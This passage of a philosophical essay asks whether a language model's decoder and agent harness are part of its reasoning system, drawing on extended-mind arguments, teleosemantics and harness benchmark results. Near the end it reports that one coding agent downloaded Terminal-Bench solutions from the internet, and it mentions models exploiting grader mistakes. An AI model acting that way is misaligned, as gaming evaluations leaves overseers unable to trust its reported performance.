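The natural reply is that the nerve and the muscle are both parts of a larger system that moves the arm. The integration argument requires only that the network and the decoder form a larger system in the same way, not that the decoder be part of the network. The pencil joke is open to a similar reply, since a single neuron doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either but still belongs to a brain that does. Adams and Aizawa can accept all this and point out that the contraction still happens only in the muscle. They say we need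 an account of what makes a process cognitive, which philosophers call a mark of the cognitive, to settle whether reasoning is like the contraction or like the movement of the arm.

They propose two requirements, both worth applying to a language model. One is that a cognitive process must involve nonderived content, which is content that doesn't depend on a social convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it should, whereas a thought about a tree is about a tree without any such agreement. The words that a decoder selects have their meanings by convention. The internal feature for "rabbit" that researchers found in Claude is a better candidate, since it came to stand for the word through training rather than by agreement, though it is debatable whether that is enough.

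If it is, the requirement would exclude a decoder running by itself, which nobody has proposed as a reasoner, but not a decoder working with a network. Adams and Aizawa explicitly leave open how much of a cognitive process has to carry content of this kind, so dividing a list of scores by a temperature could be a contentless step in a process whose other steps have content.

The other requirement is that cognitive processes form a natural kind, with regularities that a science could study. Adams and Aizawa observe that DVD players, cameras and radios process information differently from brains and from one another, so a science of brains combined with tools would cover processes too varied to share such regularities. They challenge Clark to produce an interesting regularity that covers both brains and tools.

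Such regularities exist for networks and their decoders. The network and decoder together determine the policy in reinforcement learning, as well as the chance that an answer gets through a thousand risky tokens without an error at a given temperature. The formulas hold for any network sampled with softmax. Harnesses have no comparable regularities. One piece of harness code shortens the history, another runs a compiler and a third checks permissions, and these have little in common. Any harness can be scored with a particular network, but the score doesn't describe a way of working that harnesses share.

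By this standard, the case for counting the decoder as part of the reasoning system is much stronger than the case for the harness. The case for the decoder is still incomplete, because a regularity can span two parts without being about thinking. The policy gradient, for example, applies equally well to a program that chooses which advertisement to show. The formulas do answer the objection that the network and decoder are too different to study scientifically as one system.

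Clark, in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), replies that Adams and Aizawa's own account threatens extended minds only when combined with implausible further claims. Piredda, in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017), also defends the extended mind thesis against them. These defenses do not necessarily support the third premise, because Clark and Chalmers's test concerns what a resource does, and a resource can pass it with no history of mutual change.

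Wachowski (2018), in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, a commentary on later work by Heersmink, suggests treating the whole system as a mechanism, a set of organized parts whose activities together perform a function. Grading how deeply a tool is integrated with its user assumes that the user is the truly cognitive part and the tool is an attachment. Calling the network the user and the code its resource therefore comes close to deciding the question in advance. The parts of a mechanism may be physically separate and may work together only once, so a harness that a programmer connected five minutes ago can be a full component, as it could under de Macedo's engineering definition.

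This definition of a mechanism avoids the bias toward the network, but it needs a way to tell components from background conditions. One proposal is that a component and the whole must influence each other. Spurrett describes how two biologists, Japyassú and Laland, apply this idea to spiders. Threads of different thickness respond differently to vibration, so a web sorts signals before they reach the spider. The spider also tightens some regions of the web, depending on how hungry it is and where it has caught prey, and directs its attention accordingly. Japyassú and Laland consider the web part of the spider's cognitive apparatus.

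An agent that writes its own memory file and later acts on it resembles the spider in its web. The resemblance is weaker for an ordinary decoder, because the network affects which token the decoder samples but not the rule it samples by. Two-way influence can't be the whole test, because the electricity supply would pass it too. The supply powers the computer, and a hard problem makes the computer use more power.

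### Where the parts fall on the scale

Sterelny's scale is useful for comparing the parts of the control code, though it is a poor rule for drawing a boundary. The classifications below rest on evidence from earlier experiments, and some of that evidence is limited.

| Part of the control code | Have the weights adapted to it? | Has anyone adapted it to these weights? | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
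| Plain softmax sampling | usually | no | interchangeable |
| Temperature and top-p recommended after testing | often not | yes | individualized |
| NVIDIA's delayed closing marker | yes | yes | mildly entrenched |
| Temperature module trained with the network | probably | yes | possibly entrenched |
| Small public harness for any model | varies | no | interchangeable |
| Rules evolved and trained with the airline agent | yes | yes | entrenched |
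| A maker's own coding agent | probably | probably | possibly entrenched |

Plain softmax sampling is interchangeable even though the weights have adapted to it, because the same few lines of code serve thousands of models. Similarly, learning numerals changes a child's brain, as Heersmink stresses, but the numerals don't change to suit the child, and one copy is as good as another. Colombetti and Krueger give another example of a shared resource from Sterelny, the "plots" that hung on stage in Elizabethan theaters. These charts of the play helped actors who had learned only their own lines follow the order of the scenes, and they suited the whole company rather than any particular actor.

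Unlike a cook's knives, software can be copied exactly. If a company deletes one installation of its coding agent and installs another, the network gets the same harness as before. Entrenchment must therefore hold between a set of weights and a harness design, not between two particular objects. This makes it easier to achieve, because every copy inherits it, but also easier to lose, because the company can change the design for everyone at once.

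The claim that makers' own harnesses are entrenched is plausible but hard to check. The accounts by Trivedy and Ronacher suggest that models adapt to their makers' tools, and developers presumably also adjust those tools after watching their own models fail. But an adjustment made for one model may help other models just as much. Heersmink's description of individualized books suggests a test. Sterelny's underlining is worth less to other readers, so a harness adapted to one model should be worth less to other models. The harness that evolved around Qwen also eliminated most of Gemini's failures, so most of its edits seem to have been general fixes rather than adaptations to Qwen.

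Training a network on many harnesses, as MiniMax does, raises another problem for the integration argument. If this training makes the network versatile, the network does not fit any one harness closely, and the argument implies that it does not form a single system with any of them. The argument would apply much more strongly to a rival's network that works only with its maker's harness. Yet both agents may run the same tests, read the same errors and change their plans for the same reasons. It would be strange if the second network shared its reasoning with its harness and the first did not, just because the first is more versatile.

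### The decoder's place between network and harness

Followed strictly, then, the argument supports including some harnesses in the system more strongly than it supports including the standard decoder, because people shape those harnesses around a particular model. This result is hard to accept because everything the network contributes to the harness passes through the decoder, one token at a time. A system that included the network and the harness but not the decoder would leave out the connection between them.

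One could reasonably add the decoder as a necessary link. But the decoder fails the second premise, so it would be included because of its function. If function is enough to include the decoder, it should be enough to include other parts too.

The decoder's presence at every token doesn't settle the matter either. The computer's clock is also there at every token. Nor does the decoder contribute very much information. A random draw supplies, on average,

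H = Σ_i p(i) log₂(1/p(i))

bits, where p(i) is the probability of token i. For the earlier choice between "Therefore", "Wait" and the end marker, this is 1.20 bits at a temperature of 1 and 0.64 bits at 0.5. Greedy decoding supplies none. A web page of 2,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, could in principle supply about 31,000 bits in one step, though the network could predict much of an ordinary page.

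The number of bits a part contributes is a bad measure of its share in the reasoning, although it would again favor the harness. Random noise would score highest, while a greedy decoder adds no information and is still indispensable to a long chain of reasoning. It matters more that the decoder's choice becomes the starting point for everything that follows. Heersmink calls this reciprocal information flow, and his example is a writer whose rough outline suggests details that then change the outline. Each cycle depends on the one before, which he thinks produces a much denser integration than writing down a shopping list and reading it later. A decoder takes part in thousands of such cycles in a long answer, while a harness may take part in a few dozen, although each of those can change the course of the work much more.

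A part can belong to a system even if it is interchangeable and has never adapted to the other parts. Donated blood has never adapted to the patient, but if it is of a compatible type, it carries oxygen like the patient's own blood and is part of the circulation. Similarly, a standard sampler can belong to a reasoning system, and any compatible sampler can fill that role, whether or not it was used during training.

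Each function of a harness has to be judged separately, because a harness does several kinds of work. Heersmink compares three ways of doing a sum. With pen and paper, the brain does most of the computing and the page holds the intermediate results. With an abacus, moving the beads is the computing, and with a pocket calculator, the device does nearly all of it. Code that keeps an agent's notes in its context resembles the paper, while a tool that runs the agent's program resembles the calculator. A permission check that only refuses a command is less like any of these and more like a locked door. The notes have the strongest claim to be part of the reasoning because the network reads and revises them as it works, and that claim would be just as strong on the first day the network used them.

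## Whether training history fixes what the weights are for

An agent's notes seemed to belong to its reasoning because of what they do now, but many philosophers of biology hold that a thing's past determines its function. On this view, a heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, because animals have hearts as a result of what earlier hearts did, which was pump. If trained networks have functions in this sense, shared training could matter to the boundary of the reasoning system, since the weights have their present values because of what earlier versions did with a particular decoder and harness.

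### Proper functions

Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) describes two main ways a thing can acquire what she calls a proper function. It may be a copy of earlier things that did a certain job, and exist partly because they did it. Or it may be made by a device whose own function is to get that job done, and which normally does so by making such things. In the second case the function is derived. A can opener built on a new principle is for opening cans because somebody designed it for that, even if it never opens one.

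Millikan contrasts this with Robert Cummins's account, in which a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of a larger system. By that definition, clouds have the function of making rain in the water cycle, although they aren't for anything, and a heart that can't pump has lost its function.

Things perform their proper functions only under suitable conditions. A desk lamp won't light underwater, and a mouse without oxygen won't run from a cat. Millikan argues that the normal conditions for a mouse are roughly those in which its ancestors' behavior helped them survive, not the average conditions of mice today. If somebody threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, but a vacuum wouldn't become normal for the mouse left behind.

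The same logic seems to apply to a reasoning model. Earlier versions of the weights earned rewards while a particular sampler drew the tokens and a particular harness ran the tools, so the normal conditions for the weights' function include that control code. The integration argument can then use a premise about purpose instead of one about mutual adaptation. On this version, if we can't say what the weights are for without mentioning the control code, then the reasoning they are for belongs to both the weights and the code.

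### What a logit means to the code that reads it

Millikan also holds that a signal's meaning depends partly on the mechanism that uses it. *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains this with monkeys' calls, whose meaning depends on how the hearers respond. When a call makes them do what would be right if an eagle were overhead, it means roughly that there is an eagle.

Logits are the network's signal to the decoder, and different decoders use them differently. For a softmax sampler, the gap between two logits determines how many times more often one token comes up than the other:

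p(i)/p(j) = exp((z_i − z_j)/T)

A greedy decoder uses only the order of the logits, while a sampler uses their values to set probabilities. Suppose we cube the logits from the earlier example, so that "Therefore", "Wait" and the end marker have 8, 1 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0. Cubing keeps the order, so the greedy decoder still picks "Therefore". At a temperature of 1, however, the sampler draws "Wait" 0.09% of the time instead of 24.5%.

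The same scores can be right as probabilities but wrong as a ranking. For example, the earlier student model couldn't distinguish the right step from four others. Its probabilities were as good as they could be, but ranking steps by them put a useless restatement above the right step.

Reinforcement learning also changes what a token's probability means. After training on human text, a probability of 0.245 for "Wait" is a forecast that we can check against how such texts continue. After reinforcement learning, it is more like an instruction to check the work about a quarter of the time, and it doesn't have to match any body of text.

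On Millikan's theory, the meaning of the logits depends on the decoder they were selected to serve, so switching to a greedy decoder doesn't turn them into a mere ranking. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains that sender and receiver have evolved together, so the normal conditions for each one's function include the other doing its job. An ordinary sampler meets only half of this description, because nobody altered it to suit the weights. The temperature module that Zhou and colleagues trained alongside a network comes closer to meeting it in full.

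But a signal's dependence on its user doesn't make sender and receiver one reasoner. The theory applies equally well to a monkey's call that another monkey hears and to signals from edge-detecting neurons that other areas of the same brain use. It also treats the decoder as a user of only the network's final scores. The users of an internal state, such as Claude's feature for "rabbit", are mostly later layers and later passes through the same network.

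### Is gradient descent selection?

The argument assumes that training gives weights functions much as evolution gives hearts theirs. But the two processes look quite different. Evolution works on many organisms, some of which leave more descendants than others, while gradient descent repeatedly adjusts one set of numbers.

Mathematically they are close. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the effect of natural selection on a type's share of a population as

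Δq_i = q_i (w_i − 1)

where q_i is the share and w_i the type's fitness relative to an average of 1. The policy gradient's push on a token's logit, p(i)(R(i) − J) at a temperature of 1, has the same form, although it acts on the logit and not directly on the share. Frank also shows that selection changes a population's average trait by the covariance of fitness and trait. As the variants cluster more tightly around their average, the slope of fitness across the population becomes an ordinary gradient, and the formula then describes the adjustment of a single set of parameters.

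Other results connect evolution and gradient descent more directly. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) shows that when a network learns by small random mutations, each accepted or rejected according to performance, the process is equivalent to gradient descent with added noise. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, proves that stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates an evolving asexual population once it includes a particular kind of noise, which represents genetic drift. For Adam, a more advanced method for updating weights, to do the same, its momentum term must also be changed.

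A shared form is weak evidence of shared purpose, though. Frank's law also covers Newton's method, but using that method to find the top of a curve doesn't give the resulting number a function. A thing's proper function depends on why the thing exists. For an activity to count as a function, Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, requires that it caused some members of a population to persist or reproduce more than others, where the members affect one another's chances of doing so.

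GRPO is more like animals learning from rewards than like evolution. Although the attempts in a GRPO group affect one another, they don't survive or reproduce. Instead, the network keeps a tendency to write such text. In a group of eight, a success has an advantage of 1.73 if one other attempt succeeds, but only 0.58 if five others do. Roloff writes in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Garson broadened the theory partly to cover behavior that animals learn from rewards. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) gives a related reason to take reinforcement learning seriously here. It is sensitive to what outputs achieve, and he thinks this makes the resulting systems agents, unlike those trained by supervised learning.

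The forum post *Models Don't Get Reward* warns that describing training as selection can mislead, because gradient descent doesn't simply pick whichever weights score best. If two policies earn equal rewards but a slightly less competent version of one would fail badly, training is less likely to arrive at that policy. The warning is fair, but it doesn't make training deeply different from evolution. Grimmer describes experiments with digital organisms in which high mutation rates favored types that tolerate mutation over types with the highest fitness.

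Reinforcement learning therefore seems close enough to selection for this argument, because it strengthens a tendency on the basis of what that tendency achieved, even if it is debatable whether the attempts form a population. Someone who thinks selection requires a population can appeal to derived functions instead. Engineers build a training program to produce networks that solve problems, so the networks it produces are for solving problems, regardless of how the program works.

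However, derived functions weaken the link to the training decoder, because engineers may want a network to do something different from what it did in training. If the AceReason developers wanted a model that works well at 0.6, the temperature they used in their tests, then the network's function is to work well at 0.6, even though it was trained at 0.85 and no rollout in that stage of training used 0.6.

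### How far the published work reaches

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply functions of this kind to language models. They ask whether a network's internal states can be about the world when it has learned only from text. For a state to be about something, they require that it carry information about that thing and that evolution or learning selected it for doing so. Human writing can supply the information because it reflects the world that people write about. Training for factual accuracy can supply the selection because an answer's success then depends on the facts. A state that helped produce true answers acquires the function of tracking the relevant facts, and it misrepresents them when it fails to track them.

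They argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough in limited domains. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. It developed internal states that encode whether each square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When researchers changed a square in this encoding from the opponent's to the current player's, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. No decoder sampled moves during training, so if these states have functions, they acquired them without a decoder.

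Reasoning models learn a great deal from text before reinforcement learning begins, so much of what their internal states are for may have nothing to do with the decoder or the harness. Grindrod raises a similar worry about Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that appeals to later training. He finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should determine whether a model's internal states are about anything.

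Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects the whole approach because he thinks only organisms connect with the world in the required way, through encounters that matter to them. Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, their claim covers only content, and they take no position on whether language models understand anything or have mental properties. In a 2026 blog post with the same title, they ask what bears the content in an agent that uses tools. The candidates they suggest are the base model, the whole scaffold, a planning module and the tool-using loop. They leave the question open, and it is close to the one the integration argument is meant to settle.

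### Blood, air and the grader

Even if the weights need a certain decoder to perform their function, that doesn't by itself make the decoder part of the same system. The heart needs blood, which is part of the circulatory system, but the lungs need air, and the air in a room isn't part of anyone's respiratory system. The difference might be that blood has a function of its own and air has none. By that rule the decoder would count as a part, but so would the computer's power supply, which engineers also made for a purpose.

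A trained network's normal conditions include much besides control code. A network rewarded for solving competition mathematics has its present weights partly because of the problems it was trained on, yet nobody counts those problems as part of the system that solves them.

The grader is a harder case for the argument. It scored every rollout, and the weights adapted to its scores at least as closely as to the sampler. Developers may also have adjusted the grader after watching the model exploit its mistakes. If training history alone decided what belongs to the system, there would be as much reason to include the grader as the decoder. But the grader usually isn't running when a user asks the finished model a question. That is the obvious reason to exclude it, and it concerns how the model runs now rather than how it was trained.

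### The accidental duplicate

Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a creature that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp and is physically identical to a living person. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the common intuition that Swampman's states would be about things just as ours are. This intuition counts against any theory that makes content depend on history.

Millikan accepts the unwelcome result that an accidental double's heart would not be for circulating blood, however well it did so. She says that nothing in the double could be defective, because there would be no standard for it to fall short of. Attributing purposes to it would be the same kind of mistake as taking fool's gold for gold. In her view, the right present abilities are a reliable sign of purpose, as red litmus paper is a sign of acid, but they don't constitute purpose.

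Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a "Swamp LLM", an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained one. They hold that its internal states would represent nothing, although even brief training would begin to give them functions. They also imagine a network that has only been trained to predict text but ends up, by luck, with the weights of a fully trained chatbot. In their view, its states would lack whatever content the chatbot's states owe to its later training.

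If the Swamp LLM has the same control code, prompt and random seed as its trained twin, it computes the same logits, and its decoder draws the same tokens. If the twin produces a valid proof, so does the Swamp LLM, through the same internal steps and abandoned attempts. If reasoning is a process of this kind, the duplicate reasons as much as its twin. Someone who thinks that reasoning must be about something can deny this. But on that view, the duplicate as a whole doesn't reason because it lacks the training history, which leaves open whether the trained twin's reasoning includes its decoder.

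Near-accidental duplicates of control code are common. A programmer can write a softmax sampler from the formula without seeing the code used to train a model. The new sampler shares no history with the weights, but nobody would expect the model to reason less with it, or the boundary of the model's reasoning to move.

### History as evidence

The duplicate suggests a view on which present causal organization determines what a system computes. A set of parts carries out a computation if their states cause one another in the pattern that the computation requires. Let O be a complete description of how the parts now affect one another, H their history, and C any claim about what they compute. Then

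P(C | O, H) = P(C | O)

Once we know the present organization, we learn nothing more from the training history. This reverses Millikan's comparison with litmus paper, because here the history is the sign and the present organization is what it indicates.

Her best reply is that we can't tell from a system's present organization when a part is failing. A decoder that traps a model in a loop has a causal pattern of its own, and nothing in that pattern makes the decoder a bad one. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) offers a standard that doesn't depend on training. If people design, deploy or use a system to answer questions, then answering questions is its "deployment function", and each component's function is whatever it contributes to that. The builders needn't know what the contribution is. Roman concrete resists seawater because of plate-like mineral structures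 that the Romans knew nothing about, but forming those structures was still the minerals' function.

By this standard, the looping decoder is malfunctioning, and the Swamp LLM acquires functions as soon as somebody uses it to answer questions. But deployment functions don't determine the boundary of the reasoning system either, because they depend on what system people deploy, which for a commercial agent includes the permission check and the billing code.

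Training history is still useful evidence when nobody can fully describe how a network is organized, as is nearly always true of large networks. If Anthropic disclosed that it had trained Claude in a harness that discards invented fields, Ronacher's explanation of the faulty edits would become more likely. A developer who knows that every rollout kept the model's earlier reasoning has reason to suspect that the weights rely on it, but would still have to run the model without that reasoning to find out.

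## What a collapse after replacement does and does not show

To find out whether the weights rely on a piece of control code, a developer can replace the code and see whether performance falls. If it does, the old code may have been doing part of the reasoning. But performance could also fall because the new code rejects sound choices for their form, gives the network inputs unlike those it trained on, or is simply worse. Only the first explanation would bear directly on where the reasoning system ends, so it makes sense to test the others first.

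### Right choices in the wrong form

A thin translator can test whether form is the problem. It converts each call from the form the model writes to the form the new harness requires, without changing what the call does. In the household simulation that Kim and colleagues used, it would turn `GoTo("countertop 1")` into `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="countertop 1")`. The share of the fall that form explains is then

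(S_translated − S_new) / (S_old − S_new)

where each S is the success rate in one setting. After GiGPO in the sparse harness, the larger model fell from 81.0% to 33.2% when the tools were regrouped. If a translator brought it back to 76.2%, form would explain 90% of the fall.

The translator has to be simple because a more capable one could do some of the agent's work. The model trained in the middle harness wrote `navigate_to("countertop 1")` and `go_to("dresser 1")`, which a few fixed rules could convert. It also wrote `goto_dresser()`, which doesn't specify which dresser. In a room with two dressers, the translator would have to choose one, and that choice might account for some of the recovery.

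Nearly all the trained model's calls were already well formed in the rich harness, so a translator could do little for them, and malformed calls probably explain little of the smaller drop there.

### Unfamiliar inputs

New control code also changes what the network reads. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the AI evaluation organization METR had GPT-5 work alone in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 offered further help to a user who didn't exist. METR suggests that the lack of dialogue with a user may have made these conditions unlike the model's training.

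A short retraining in the new setting can test whether unfamiliarity explains the collapse. If the network already has the necessary skills, it should recover much faster than it first learned them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 100 extra training steps closed 57% of the gap for the rich harness but only 16% for the middle one. Unfamiliarity could therefore explain much of the gap for the rich harness, while closing the gap for the middle one seems to require more than a brief adjustment.

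The comparison needs a control group that gets the same extra training in the old setting, since more training may help in either setting. Even then, recovery doesn't prove that the old code was useless. If a developer removed the airline agent's baggage formula and retrained the agent, the network might memorize the formula, and performance would recover because the network now did the calculation that the code used to do. A gentler test is to put a few correct calls in the prompt, so the model can adjust without changes to its weights.

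### When the new code is worse for everyone

Researchers can test whether the new code is worse in itself by running an untrained model with both the old and the new code. Kim and colleagues did this and found that, before training, their larger model did no worse with the regrouped tools, so its collapse after training needs another explanation.

This control works poorly if the untrained model fails at nearly everything. On tasks that involve moving two objects, the small untrained models scored zero in most harnesses, which would hide any difference between those harnesses. GPT-5 Mini, a stronger model that Kim and colleagues didn't train, completed 17.1% of these tasks in the sparse harness and 61.0% in the rich one. Testing a strong outside model can therefore reveal a difference that testing a weak one would not, although the strong model's training may have included similar tools.

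### A missing step

If the old code did part of the reasoning, replacing it should damage the reasoning itself. To check, researchers can give the model the same history with the old code and with the new code, then compare what it writes up to its next action. Suppose that in both cases the model works out that the mug is probably on the countertop and decides to go there, but only the old code carries out the call. Then the reasoning up to that point is intact and only the execution has failed. The comparison has to stop at that action because an error message would affect everything the model writes next.

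Two failures in the Salesforce study show the difference, although both followed a change to the weights, not the harness. In the payroll audit, the retrained Qwen had the right result but never submitted it. In another task, Yu and colleagues asked Gemma how many approved reviews a website had. The evolved harness's instructions were to filter the reviews by status and then read the total. The original Gemma did this and correctly answered 346. After imitation training, its reasoning changed as well as its answer. It never planned to filter the list, so it read the total for all reviews and answered 351.

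Unchanged text is only partial evidence of unchanged reasoning, since much of a network's computation never appears in what it writes. Comparing texts is also of little use for judging a new decoder, because the decoder changes the text directly. For example, greedy decoding can remove "Wait" and the check of the working that would have followed, even though the network still assigns the same scores to the same text. This is probably the clearest case of new control code removing a step of reasoning. But it does little to support the integration argument, because any ordinary sampler could restore the step, and most of the looping seems to originate before reinforcement learning.

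Another, more direct test for a missing part is to restore its function in a different form. In the frozen task described earlier, restoring only the most recent reasoning brought DeepSeek V4 Flash back to its full score. A short summary of the reasoning in different words would be an even better test. If the summary worked as well, the model needed the information and not the particular format it had learned to read.

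### Two sets of weights, two harnesses

These tests explain a particular drop in performance. Researchers can measure how well weights and control code fit each other by running each of two sets of weights with each of two sets of control code, as in the temperature experiment proposed earlier. Yu and colleagues' averages cover all four combinations.

| Qwen's weights | Original harness | Evolved harness | Gain from the evolved harness |
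|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.2% | 78.0% | 48.8 points |
| After imitating Gemini | 35.5% | 63.1% | 27.6 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two gains:

I = (78.0 − 29.2) − (63.1 − 35.5) = 48.8 − 27.6 = 21.2 points

As in the temperature formula, a fixed advantage for either harness or either set of weights cancels out. The standard error of I is about 1.8 points, based on the errors that Yu and colleagues report for the four averages, so the interaction is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is also positive on all seven tasks, from 6.9 points for code refactoring to 43.7 for payroll auditing.

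But an interaction can arise without any special fit between weights and harness. Suppose an agent finishes 80% of its tasks in one harness and 40% in another, and one set of weights gets 90% of finished tasks right and another gets 60%. Moving from the worse harness to the better one raises the better weights' score from 36% to 72% and the worse weights' score from 24% to 48%. The gains are 36 and 24 points, so the interaction is 12 points, even though the better harness doubles both scores.

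The Salesforce result is stronger than this because the ranking of the weights reverses when the harness changes. Imitation raised success by 6.3 points in the original harness and lowered it by 14.9 in the evolved one. No rescaling that preserves the order of scores, including multiplication, can produce this reversal.

But even a reversal doesn't explain how the weights fit the harness. The simpler explanation given earlier, that the evolved harness already supplied most of what imitation could teach, fits these numbers too. Suppose imitation lowers success by d points in both harnesses, but also teaches knowledge that adds k points only in the original one. The change is then −d = −14.9 in the evolved harness and k − d = 6.3 in the original, so k is 21.2, which equals the interaction. This explanation is also consistent with Qwen following the evolved harness's calculation instructions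 in 30.8% of attempts before imitation and 76.1% afterwards, since the increase means that abandoning them wasn't why its success fell.

### Why fit is not parthood

At most, then, the interaction shows that these weights and this harness do relatively well together. It doesn't show that the harness is part of what reasons. Imagine two mathematicians, one who reads only French and one who reads only Japanese, taking the same exam in both languages. Each scores 100% in one language and zero in the other, so the interaction is

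(100 − 0) − (0 − 100) = 200 points

A collapse after one component is replaced does not by itself show that both components do part of the reasoning. Suppose two mathematicians read different languages, and each scores 100% on an exam in their own language and 0% on the same exam in the other's. No interaction between percentage scores can be larger, but nobody would say that the exam paper does part of the mathematics, and a translator would remove the whole effect.

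The lack of an interaction also doesn't show that a part lies outside the system. A crossed test of two patients and two compatible blood supplies would show no interaction, but the blood is still part of each patient's circulation. To decide whether a part belongs to the reasoning, we need to know what it does during the reasoning, and the four averages in a crossed design don't measure that.

### Monkeys with a new decoder

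Brain-machine interfaces offer the closest biological comparison. Researchers in this field also use the word "decoder", but for a program that turns the activity of neurons into movements of a cursor or robot arm. Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, first trained two macaques to move a cursor to one of eight targets by moving an arm. They recorded neurons in the motor cortex during these movements and fitted a decoder that predicted the angles of the shoulder and elbow. Then they restrained the arm and let the decoder move the cursor. For each angle X, the decoder computes

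X(t) = b + Σ_{u,i} a_{ui} N_i(t − u)

where N_i(t − u) is the firing rate of neuron i at u time steps before t, each a_{ui} is a fixed weight and b is a constant. It uses ten steps, each a tenth of a second long.

The researchers kept both the decoder and the chosen neurons fixed for up to 19 days, so only the monkeys adapted. The monkeys improved with practice and eventually could control the cursor accurately from the start of each session.

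Ganguly and Carmena then substituted a newly trained decoder that predicted arm movements as well as the old one but weighted some of the neurons differently. Performance dropped, but it recovered rapidly when they restored the old decoder, which shows that the monkeys hadn't lost their skill. With the new decoder, the neural activity the monkeys had learned to produce no longer moved the cursor correctly.

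One monkey then practiced with both decoders each day, with a different target color for each. By the fourth day, it succeeded in 97.5% of trials with one and 99% with the other. Nine of its 15 recorded neurons responded differently to the direction of movement depending on the decoder, so the monkey had learned a second pattern of activity without losing the first. In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the decoder's weights so that it no longer predicted arm movements reliably, and the monkey succeeded in 94% of trials on days three to eight.

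The monkeys' quick relearning suggests that a large initial drop in performance can come from a mismatch that a little training would remove. A language model with fixed weights has no equivalent of those four days of practice. It can adjust only to what it reads in its context, so the same kind of mismatch can last indefinitely.

Later researchers also let the decoder change. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, a review of this work, calls the result a coadaptive system. Completely retraining the decoder every day disrupts learning, while occasional adjustments allow the animal to develop much the same skill as it does with a fixed decoder. Models of such systems have shown that they can become unstable if the brain and the decoder learn at badly matched rates. A toy case shows one way this could happen. If the brain corrects a share α of an error e while the decoder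 corrects a share β, the remaining error is

(1 − α − β) e

If two parts of a system each correct 30% of the same error at every step, the error shrinks to 40% of its previous size each time. If each part corrects the whole error, together they produce an equal error in the opposite direction, and this repeats forever. Changing weights and a harness at the same time could cause the same problem.

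None of these researchers concludes that the decoder was part of the animal's mind. Ganguly and Carmena conclude that the motor cortex formed a stable map for using the device, and compare this map to a long-term memory. *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces* comes closer to describing a joint system, because it calls the mapping from neurons to cursor a "neuroprosthetic circuit". But this circuit moves a cursor, and the review describes what the monkey learned as a skill in controlling a disembodied device.

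Lebedev's 2017 commentary on *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* accepts that the monkeys learned to use fixed decoders but doubts the paper's account of how their neurons changed. Suppose each spike of a neuron moves the cursor three units right and four up. If the neuron's firing is unrelated to that of the other neurons, it will seem to prefer a direction about 53 degrees above horizontal because of the decoder's weights, even if it fires at random. Lebedev therefore wants to distinguish the map in the cortex from the map in the decoder. He also mentions the "embodiment" of neural prostheses, which concerns whether a device becomes part of the body, not whether it thinks.

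### Claude outside Claude Code

If models were closely fitted to their makers' harnesses, they should usually do worse in other harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 is a widely cited counterexample. *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that it scored 58.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Anthropic's own Claude Code and 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA, an outside harness. *Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) cites the low Claude Code score and argues that the best harness is the one designed for the task, which may not be the one used in training.

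The size of the gap is doubtful, though. qepo17 (2026), in *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, lists an even higher score of 81.8% for the same model in ForgeCode. But Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* reports that ForgeCode's agent had downloaded solutions from the internet in several trials, and that the team rescored those trials as zero. TechInformed reports that the model scored 62.9% in Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own harness. That is only 4.9 points above its score in Claude Code.

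The benchmark was also faulty. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Some had relied on online resources that later changed, some allowed too few computing resources for at least one valid approach, and others had instructions that didn't match their tests. Among the model and harness pairs the team compared, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, at 12.1%. If that means percentage points, its score rose to about 70%, and faulty tasks had caused much of its apparent trouble in Claude Code.

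The official results for version 2.1 allow a cleaner comparison, because Terminal-Bench ran both harnesses itself.

| Model | Maker's harness | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Fable | 83.1% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% |

Five of the six models scored higher in their makers' harnesses than in Terminus 2, by 0.4 to 5.2 points, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 8.1 points lower. Each score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so most of the individual differences could be noise. The pattern suggests a small advantage for makers' harnesses, but it can't show whether they suit their own models in particular or are slightly better than Terminus 2 for any model. Testing that would require running Claude in Codex and GPT in Claude Code, and these official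 results include neither.

The advantage seems negligible for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 87.4% in Codex (Snorkel AI, *Terminal-Bench 2.1*) and 87.3% in Terminus 2 (Vals AI, *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, 2026), although different organizations ran the two tests.

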